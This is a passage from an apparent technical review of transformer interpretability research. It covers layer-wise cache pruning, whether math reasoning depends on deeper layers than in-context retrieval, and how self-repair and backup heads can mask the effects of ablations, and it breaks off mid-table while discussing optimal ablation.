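One study pruned one layer's cache at a time in Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, without retraining, and had the models summarize long documents. Pruning some layers did far more harm than pruning others, but the most sensitive layers differed between models and even between collections of documents. For some layers, pruning made no difference or slightly improved the summaries. The study standardizes scores within each model and collection, so its curves show the layers' relative sensitivity but not how much the summaries worsen.

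Pruning the sensitive layers also made the summaries shorter. Across layers, the correlation between length and quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer conclude that these layers help sustain generation. However, the quality score counts words shared with a reference summary, and a summary that stops early will usually share fewer. A sensitive layer may therefore have more effect on when the model stops generating than on the information the model has about the document.

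They next removed 60% of the whole cache and compared ways of dividing the cuts among layers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of HotpotQA questions correctly with its full cache and 47% when every layer lost the same share. Sparing the two middle layers, 16 and 17, raised accuracy to 66%. These layers also contain the gather and aggregate heads, but the match is less convincing because another version that spared two middle layers and divided the remaining cuts differently scored only 45%. Gemma's summaries of government reports were worse when the middle layers were spared than when all layers were pruned equally.

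The pruning rule can itself hurt performance for reasons that have little to do with depth. The model processes the prompt in blocks of 1,024 tokens and prunes after each block. If the question comes at the end, the model may discard the relevant fact before it processes the question.

A more cautious method hides only the oldest tokens, and more of them in higher layers. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, argue that nearby tokens have absorbed the content of distant ones by the upper half of the stack, so the later layers need not go through the whole text again. In a model with $N$ layers, their window hides the following share of the text in layer $l$, apart from the first few tokens:

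$$1 - 0.7^{\,(l - N/2)/(N/2)} \quad \text{for } l \ge N/2$$

This share grows from zero in the middle of the model to just under 30% at the top. Models that combined this window with two other shortcuts stayed close to their original accuracy without retraining. That is compatible with the damage Oh and colleagues saw, because their cutoff hid both the recent and the oldest parts of the prompt.

Upper layers can do without far more of the prompt if the discarded part is irrelevant to the question. In *ILRe*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a long text through only the first few layers of a version of Llama 3.1 8B built for very long prompts. They used the question's attention in the third layer to select about 4,000 tokens, then ran those tokens and the question through the whole model. On a set of long-context tests with 128K tokens of text, the model scored 84.0 with this method and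 70.2 when it read everything. The upper layers still had full access to the selected passages, so the experiment shows only that they could do without the other 97% of the text.

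## Does reasoning depend on deeper layers than retrieval?

The evidence so far does not show that reasoning depends on deeper layers than retrieval. Removing a single middle or deep layer can make a model fail at math problems, and several studies conclude that reasoning depends on those layers. But in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, most of these layers are close to the ones that retrieve facts from the prompt. The studies also tend to test retrieval with a single choice or a short answer, and reasoning with a long written solution, where one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

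### The case for deeper layers

Song and colleagues tested reasoning with GSM8K. They removed one layer at a time from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, which wrote out its solutions after seeing one or four worked examples. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy most, in the worst cases by more than 0.5. They then removed the 32 heads of layer 35 one at a time. Removing certain heads lowered accuracy by about 0.6, but removing most of the others made little or no difference. Llama 3.1 8B also did much worse on GSM8K without some of its middle and deep layers, although it needed only its first few layers for key-value retrieval. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning, unlike retrieval, relies heavily on deeper layers.

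Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found an even sharper pattern. They zeroed the weights of whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B and the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the models on GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Accuracy fell most, by 60–80%, without layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory, the largest drops were only 10–30%.

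Nepal and colleagues compared each base model with three versions that had been trained further, one to follow instructions, one to imitate a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one using reinforcement learning to solve problems. All four depended on largely the same critical layers, for both easy and hard problems. Nepal and colleagues infer that these layers acquire their role during pretraining.

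Experiments on vision-language models provide some support. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, skipped one layer at a time in such a model and gave it text-only problems from GSM8K and MATH500. Skipping layers in the last third did most of the damage. They also froze some layers while training a model on visual problems by reinforcement learning. Freezing the middle or last third removed most of the benefit of the training, but freezing the first third mattered much less. The freezing results show where the training made useful changes, but some of the reasoning may happen in other layers.

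### How deep the critical layers are

The critical layers are shallower than these conclusions suggest. The table compares them with the layers that perform lookups in the same models, which Bick and colleagues identified in Llama and He and colleagues identified in Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Critical layers for math | Share of depth | Layers that look up a fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 and 18 of 32 | 0.47 and 0.56 | 16 and 17 (0.50 and 0.53) |
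| Qwen3-8B | 6, 23 and 35 of 36 | 0.17, 0.64 and 0.97 | around 20 (0.56), and near the top |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 of 28 | 0.82 | not located |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the two critical layers for math are on either side of the two layers that contain the gather and aggregate heads. Only in Qwen2.5 7B is the critical layer clearly deeper than where a lookup usually happens, and no one has located the lookup in that model with a comparable experiment.

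In Qwen3-8B, layer 6 is shallow and layer 35 is the last. No attention block follows layer 35, so whatever it adds at one position can influence other positions only through the token the model generates. Its heads can help choose that token, but they can't compute an intermediate result for a later layer to use. Some of them may copy numbers from the problem into the solution, since some of the layers this model uses to retrieve names are also near the top. Song and colleagues tested key-value retrieval only on Llama models, so they did not check whether removing these heads from Qwen3-8B would also impair retrieval.

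In their distillation experiments, Song and colleagues repeated the layer removals on Llama 3.1 8B and on a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. Both models were most sensitive to losing shallow and middle layers, with drops of 0.6 or more, and Song and colleagues say the deeper layers play a stabilizing role. These results are hard to reconcile with their general claim that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers.

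Removing single heads from the distilled model had little effect, lowering accuracy by at most about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30. The last figure would be about 11 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, which could be chance. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that much of this model's reasoning depends on a few specialized heads. The large effects in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B support such a claim far better, but only for that model.

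Song and colleagues also replaced the attention output matrix of one layer at a time in the distilled model with the original model's. Accuracy fell by up to 0.06 for early and middle layers and hardly at all for later ones. When they replaced layers cumulatively, accuracy fell by up to 0.4 after only the first few. This could mean that the early layers contain much of what the model gained from distillation, or that layers from two different models work poorly together. They conclude that distillation spreads reasoning across the layers. However, Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers before and after distillation, in what appears to be the same pair of models.

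*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) places reasoning mostly in shallower layers than recall. It identifies layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialized for reasoning, and 15 layers between 3 and 25 as specialized for recalling facts. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy on linguistic puzzles by 14% and recall by 3%, while disabling the recall components did roughly the reverse. Linguistic puzzles differ from math problems, so these results and the math results may both be right, in which case different kinds of reasoning depend on layers at different depths.

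### One choice or a whole solution

Song and colleagues scored key-value retrieval by likelihood, comparing the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. For GSM8K, the model had to write a solution. The two tests therefore differ in scoring method as well as in the ability they measure.

In an experiment on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, they show that the scoring method affects which layers appear to matter. When they scored the options by likelihood, only removing the earliest layers seriously hurt performance. When the models had to generate text until they reached an answer, removing middle and deep layers also hurt performance substantially. The questions were the same, so the scoring method alone can produce the contrast that Song and colleagues attribute to the difference between retrieval and reasoning.

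Results on math problems scored by likelihood confirm this. On the multiple-choice set MathQA, removing early layers from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, or 0.08 with a second scoring method. Removing middle layers also lowered accuracy somewhat, but removing deep layers did not cause the sharp drops seen on GSM8K.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the comparison question by question, using questions that a model could answer before pruning both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still picked it from the list. In those cases, the model had kept the knowledge needed to recognize the answer.

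Long answers also give errors more opportunities to matter. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an ablation makes each token wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that any wrong token ruins the answer. An answer of $n$ tokens then survives with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Share of tokens made wrong | One-token answer survives | 200-token solution survives |
|---|---|---|
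| 0.1% | 99.9% | 82% |
| 1% | 99% | 13% |
| 2% | 98% | 2% |

A multiple-choice test could hardly distinguish the layers in the first two rows, but on long solutions only the second would look critical. Real errors are not independent, and they don't always ruin a solution. A model can replace one word with another harmlessly, and it sometimes corrects a mistake. But each wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model continues. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that early deviations in a pruned model persisted and spread to later tokens, and that generation could collapse within a few steps.

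The scoring also makes the contrast between TriviaQA and math larger in Nepal and colleagues' study. They counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, whereas a math solution had to end with the right number, which required getting every necessary calculation right.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed groups of components from two hybrid models. GSM8K accuracy fell to 0% in nearly every case, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, mostly fell by less than 6%. If almost any large ablation reduces GSM8K accuracy to zero, the score can't show which component does the reasoning.

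### Arithmetic in a single token

Removing a layer can also break a calculation whose answer is one token long, so accumulated errors are not the whole explanation. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, asked models questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. On 200 such problems, removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B greatly reduced accuracy. These were roughly the same layers whose removal hurt accuracy on GSM8K.

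The written solutions show the same weakness. Nepal and colleagues asked the models how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5 7B set up the problem correctly but computed 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that 20/8 is 4. Both models still wrote fluent text with sensible steps, so they lost the ability to calculate accurately more than the ability to plan a solution.

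Length alone also doesn't explain why summaries survive. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and had them write summaries, programs and math solutions. Math and code performance dropped sharply when particular layers were removed, and those layers differed by model and task. Summaries remained largely stable unless the removal disrupted the model's writing in general. Summaries tolerate small errors better than programs, which won't run with a single wrong bracket.

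Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5 7B sharply increased the number of programs with unmatched brackets. Closing brackets correctly requires tracking which ones are open, but no arithmetic. The layer that looked specialized for mathematics therefore seems to contribute to other tasks that demand exact output.

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then trained the shortened models on solutions that the intact models had written for GSM8K's training problems. This retraining restored only part of the lost ability.

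| Model | GSM8K, intact | Shortened | Shortened and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The removed layers were therefore useful and hard to replace with modest training, but they may not have been specialized for reasoning, since a shorter model has less capacity for everything.

Only attention lets one position read another, so finding where a model reads its prompt requires testing attention and the MLP separately, as Nepal and colleagues did. In layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B and layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, both contributed to the damage from removing the layer. In Llama's layer 18, removing attention had little effect, while removing the MLP did about as much harm as removing the whole layer. Layer 18 is therefore critical for math, but the final position does not have to read the problem there.

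These results suggest that in Llama 3.1 8B, attention in layers 15–17 may bring the numbers to the final position, where the MLP in layer 18 helps to calculate with them. This order fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the model uses the tokens of a sum until about the middle of the stack. If this order is right, the calculation happens above the retrieval, but only by a layer or two. Other models may work differently, since Llemma needed attention up to the top layer to add numbers.

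### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem within a single pass through its layers, each step that uses an earlier result must happen above the layer that produced it. Problems with more steps should therefore involve higher layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, a weighted average of layer numbers:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

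Here $e_l$ measures how much skipping layer $l$ changes the computation at later positions. The score rises if a model uses its upper layers more. It did not rise with the difficulty of problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, or with the number of hops required by questions from MQuAKE. Within individual arithmetic problems, the numbers for later steps were not used in higher layers than the numbers for earlier steps.

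The evidence is limited because it comes from only 20 examples per level. The score also measures only what a layer contributes to later positions, so it would miss any extra computation the upper layers did for the token the model is about to write.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reached a similar result with other measures. Models used about the same share of their depth for HellaSwag, GSM8K and the difficult high-school competition problems in AIME24. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the models they were trained from. Their better reasoning therefore seems to come from writing more tokens, not from using more layers per token.

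Averages over a written solution may hide a difference, since a hard problem can consist of many easy steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by requiring one-token answers, so the models could not write down intermediate steps. Each prompt describes a chain of two to ten family relations, such as a man's son and that son's sister, and ends just before the word for how the last person is related to the first.

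They first read predictions from each layer with the logit lens. In all models, words for family relations became likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains. In some larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. This is the clearest sign in these studies that harder reasoning can need deeper layers.

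In a transplant experiment, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, then restored its original vector at different layers and positions. With longer chains, the models generally began to pass information between tokens in lower layers. They used more layers because they both started earlier and finished later.

Damage near the top of a model is hard to interpret because the last layers can change whether an answer appears even when they didn't work it out. Curth and colleagues found an example in Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model. When they read its predictions from intermediate layers, its accuracy on ten-link chains was up to 50%. Accuracy was only 10% at the last layer, where the model often predicted a blank line to fill in instead of the answer. They suspect that the model needed a different prompt format.

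Multi-hop questions about a document offer another view of successive steps. To find the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire, a reader must first find the year of the fire. Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, examined such questions from MuSiQue, which come divided into sub-questions. For each layer of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the paragraphs by how much attention the question gave them:

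$$\text{score}(p) = \max_{t \in p,\; q} \; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{h}_{q t}$$

The maximum is over the tokens $t$ of paragraph $p$ and the tokens $q$ of the question, and $H$ is the number of heads. Earlier layers tended to favor the paragraph for the first sub-question, and later layers favored the paragraphs for sub-questions that depended on the first one's answer. The layers that ranked the right paragraphs highest were mostly in the second half of the model.

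We would expect this order if a model answers the sub-questions one after another in a single pass. However, Fu and colleagues measured only attention, so the models may not have used what they attended to. The trend is also clearest in smoothed curves. Even if the models do work this way, the later step is also a lookup, so reasoning would reach higher layers than simple retrieval because it includes a second retrieval that can only happen after the first.

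### Reasoning written out over many tokens

With a chain of thought, the model doesn't have to fit all the steps into one pass. In the reading problem, once the model has written "300 minutes", that number enters at layer 0 like any other token. The model then only has to look it up and divide by 60, and it can reread the problem if necessary. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought as a form of recurrence that makes up for the lack of composition within the layers. However, apart from the vectors stored in its cache, the model can carry forward only what it writes down.

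A model that writes out its reasoning therefore needs only enough layers for the hardest single step, not for the whole solution. Many of the steps involve retrieval, which explains why masking retrieval heads hurt Mistral's math mainly when it wrote them out.

Measurements taken before a model starts writing also suggest that much of the computation happens later. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B to predict the right option of a multiple-choice question from the vector at the final position. For two sets of questions about scientific and medical facts, accuracy rose steadily through the middle and late layers.

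On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and MathQA, the classifier's accuracy peaked at 0.29–0.34 in Llama and OLMo, little better than the 0.24 and 0.28 from always choosing the most common option. In Qwen, accuracy began to rise around layer 20 of 28 and reached 0.46 on LogiQA and 0.35 on MathQA. If these models worked out such answers in their deep layers before writing, the classifier would probably be more accurate there. But the answer could still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Wang and colleagues did no ablations and make no causal claim.

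They also found that the wording of the prompt can cause differences between benchmarks in the lowest layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share of near-zero values in the vector at the final position varied considerably across 24 benchmarks. When every prompt ended with the same word, the variation shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed substantially. If reasoning and retrieval prompts end differently, a difference between them in these layers may therefore come from their format.

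Oh and colleagues' retrained Llama 3.1 8B offers the closest comparison of how far up its layers a model must read the prompt for retrieval and for reasoning. When the upper half of the layers could not attend to the prompt, performance fell far less on GSM8K math problems than on the needle test. Math problems are much shorter than the needle test's texts, which may explain part of the difference. The model could also attend to its own written steps in every layer, so it needed the original problem less in the upper half.

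## Can the rest of the model hide the effect of an ablation?

The rest of the model can hide the effect of an ablation, sometimes almost completely. Removing the three attention heads that GPT-2 Small normally uses to copy a name into its answer reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Information can also get around an ablation through tokens that the experimenter left connected. Accuracy can stay the same while the signal behind it weakens, as happened when Qwen3.5-9B lost its address layers and still scored 1.00. An ablation with no visible effect is therefore weak evidence that the layer does nothing.

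### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how it does so. In the intact model, the right name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, attend from the final position to the right name and raise its logit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three with averages from similar sentences about other people, the gap between the two logits shrank by only 5%.

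They then identified the eight heads that now influenced the answer most and called them backup heads. In the intact model, four already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favored the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model, which should teach it to manage without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with that layer's attention output on other prompts.

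They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit when the unembedding matrix is applied to that output alone. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they may need.

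Later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less once attention had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

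### Partial repair with several causes

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single heads and ordinary text, in models from several families. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, and the damage reveals less than half of what the head contributed.

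Repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablated head, so the prediction improved. Rushing and Nanda therefore doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One is a side effect of rescaling. Before the unembedding matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the factor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds,

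$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, although no other component has changed its output. This can happen even in the last layer, where no later attention head could compensate. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

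In the other mechanism, anti-erasure, an ablation stops MLP neurons from cancelling part of what a head normally writes. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia 160M, the neurons involved differed between prompts.

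Attention heads can cancel each other's output in the same way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's logit if earlier layers predict the word and it already appears in the text. This helps keep the model from completing "All's fair in love and" with "love". Ablating the name movers leaves the head with less to suppress. This head and a similar one in layer 11 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task with Mary and John. The backup heads responded through a different mechanism.

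### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. The models had to answer "true" or "false". In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

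Instead of only deleting the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\bigl[a(x)-a(x')\bigr]$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much a later component $r$, such as another neuron, supported the right verdict at each setting, and found that the contribution followed a straight line:

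$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

$E_r(\lambda)$ is the component's support for the correct verdict, and it is negative when the component works against that verdict. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative slope opposes the core's signal and is called a counterweight, while one with a positive slope is called a relay.

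A counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes $-0.5$ in the intact model and $+0.5$ when the core's signal is gone. In this account, it responds to the core in the same proportion whether or not anyone intervenes, but an experimenter who saw only these two values might conclude that the ablation had activated a backup.

Of 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at $\lambda = 1$, $0$ and $-1$, then checked them at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$. The typical error was 9% of the range of a component's contribution. This is evidence against backups that stay off until the signal falls below some threshold. The size of the slope also correlated (0.73) with how well the core's output matched the input that the component responds to, a match they calculated from the weights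 alone. This supports the claim that the opposition exists before any ablation.

On this scale, deleting an output can reverse or exaggerate its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron activates at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, a far stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. On the false statement, zero corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, which exaggerates the correct signal. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements is close to neutral overall, but not for every pair.

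The evidence for a single explanation is narrow. It comes from one true/false task with a one-word answer and from the name task in GPT-2 Small. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights. In the true/false task, the researchers chose components whose weights are tied to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Nobody has tested the rule on long prompts or written solutions.

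The two views are largely compatible. The neurons and heads that cancel earlier output fit the description of counterweights. Rescaling doesn't, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. This doesn't refute the earlier estimate of 30%, because their main intervention swaps a signal for its opposite, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as deletion tends to. Even if a counterweight was already present before an ablation, the damage still understates what the removed component contributed.

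Neighboring layers oppose each other in intact models too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, mainly in the first two thirds of the model. When they increased a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more, almost in proportion. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, especially in the early layers. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so opposition between neighboring layers can't be the only cause of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the compensation after removal may be a separate mechanism.

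### Finding backups after removing the primary heads

If either of two components is enough for a task, removing one of them tells an experimenter nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of primary heads. With $S$ as the primary set and $u$ as the candidate, the score is

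$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z_M$ is the list of logits after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a change in logits alters the model's predictions. A head scores zero if removing it matters equally with and without the primary heads. A backup head scores high because removing it matters much more once the primary heads are gone.

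Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where the eight backups were already known. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the gap between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ranked the other 141 heads by several scores and checked how well each ranking separated the backups from the rest:

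| Score | AUC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Damage from removing the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best score computed in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Damage after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Increase in damage after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

Single ablation was thus little better than chance at finding the backups. Despite the high AUC, the top of the list may include heads that are not backups, because average precision, which is stricter about the highest ranks, was 0.557. But the top-ranked heads do contribute to the repair. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not compensate, the gap between the names shrank by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads at their normal outputs instead shrank it by 0.27.

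The ranking depended on removing the right heads first. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the AUC was only 0.40, so an experimenter must already know the primary heads. Each candidate takes two runs of the model, or about 2,000 runs for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 524,000 to test every pair of heads.

Evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 12 further tests on four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared the ranking with a direct measure of how much repair each head performed. The ranking and the direct measure agreed better than chance in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

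### Leaks through intermediate tokens

Even if no component compensates, attention knockout can miss a dependence if the blocked content still reaches the model's output through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* left this possible when it blocked attention from the final position of Qwen3-VL-8B to the question in all 36 layers. Accuracy on 250 yes/no questions fell only from 0.588 to 0.532.

We can't tell from these numbers how much content leaked, because accuracy was less than 0.09 above chance (about 0.5) before the block lowered it by 0.056. When the question came before the image instead of after it, the same block changed accuracy by only 0.004. The question could still affect the answer through the image, because its earlier position allowed it to change the vectors of the image tokens. Blocking access to those vectors lowered accuracy by 0.096.

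Other tokens do not always supply the content that an ablation blocks. When He and colleagues blocked only the final position's attention to a name in Qwen3-8B, nearly all answers were wrong. The outcome depends on the prompt and the model, so an experimenter has to check each time.

One way to check is to find which positions hold the content at each depth. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged parts of a prompt, then restored the original vectors at selected positions and measured the change in the right answer's logit. In a 10-layer model they trained on number sequences, restoring a damaged position in layer 0 had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. By layers 3–4, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from restoring the final position. The effect moved in the same order in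 pretrained language models, though the depth of the shift varied with the task. Hiding the original tokens after the shift can't test whether the model needs their content, because other positions already hold it.

Garg and Beck also ablated up to all eight heads in one layer of the small model, and accuracy on damaged sequences stayed close to normal. They infer that recovery does not depend on the heads of any single layer. However, they averaged the result over the ablated layers, which could hide one layer that matters.

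### What better tests cost

**Joint ablation** can expose layers that compensate for each other. A 32-layer model has a manageable 496 pairs of layers, but heads can be combined in far more ways. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the name task has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Using a targeted search, they found subsets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original gap between the names. Even this carefully studied circuit was therefore incomplete. Removing more components also makes general damage more likely, so each test needs random controls.

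Sia and colleagues also performed a joint ablation by masking every layer from a chosen one to the top of the model. This prevents higher layers from compensating for one another, but it identifies only a depth, not the specific layers that do the reading.

A transplant can reveal a role that deletion misses, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B's address layers, because a false signal can override a backup. It can also show no effect if several groups of layers carry the same signal, as in Qwen3.5-27B. The experimenter needs pairs of prompts that line up token for token but lead to different, predictable answers. Testing every position of a 1,000-token prompt in 32 layers would take 32,000 runs.

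An experimenter can measure a component's own contribution by holding later components at their normal outputs so that they cannot compensate. Rushing and Nanda suggest not replacing outputs with zeros, keeping the rescaling factor fixed, or changing a component's output only along chosen paths. These methods reduce distortions, but a measurement restricted to the direct path misses any effect the component has by supplying information to later layers.

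Reading the model's internal state can show damage that disappears before the final answer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested this in models that make predictions from tables of data. Predictions decoded right after a skipped layer were sometimes much worse, but the final predictions had largely recovered. These readings add little computing time, but the experimenter has to know where to look. Zeng and colleagues could measure the fall in attention in Qwen3.5-9B only because they had already found the layer that performs the lookup.

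## When does damage from an ablation show what a layer does?

Damage from an ablation shows what a layer does only if the experimenter can rule out other causes. Replacing a layer's output can give later layers values unlike any they received in training, and it can impair the model's use of language in general. Either effect would lower retrieval scores, even if the layer has nothing to do with retrieval. The evidence is stronger if one ablation lowers scores on only one of two tests and a second ablation lowers scores on only the other. No published study appears to have shown this for in-context retrieval and reasoning.

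### Deleting information and adding false information

An ablation removes the information in a component's output, but the value that replaces the output may also give the layers above misleading information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the first effect "deletion" and the second "spoofing".

Suppose the answer is Mary in half of the prompts and John in the other half, and a component outputs +1 for Mary and −1 for John. The model gives the right name a probability of 0.99, but would give it 0.5 if the component's output were 0. The model's loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.01 when the component is intact and 0.69 when its output is fixed at 0. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from another random prompt, that output signals the wrong name half the time, and the average loss is 2.31. Both replacements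 remove the same information, so the extra loss comes from spoofing, where the inserted output signals the wrong name.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace a component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;\, A := a),\; M(x)\bigr)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $x$, $M(x; A:=a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions. Any replacement that does not depend on the prompt removes all the information about the prompt in the component's output. If such a replacement does more damage than $a^*$, the excess must be spoofing. A random replacement cannot do less damage than $a^*$ on average, because its expected damage is an average over constants, none of which has lower expected damage than $a^*$.

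Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. As a reference, they replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This changes little else, so it should cause little confusion.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the reference |
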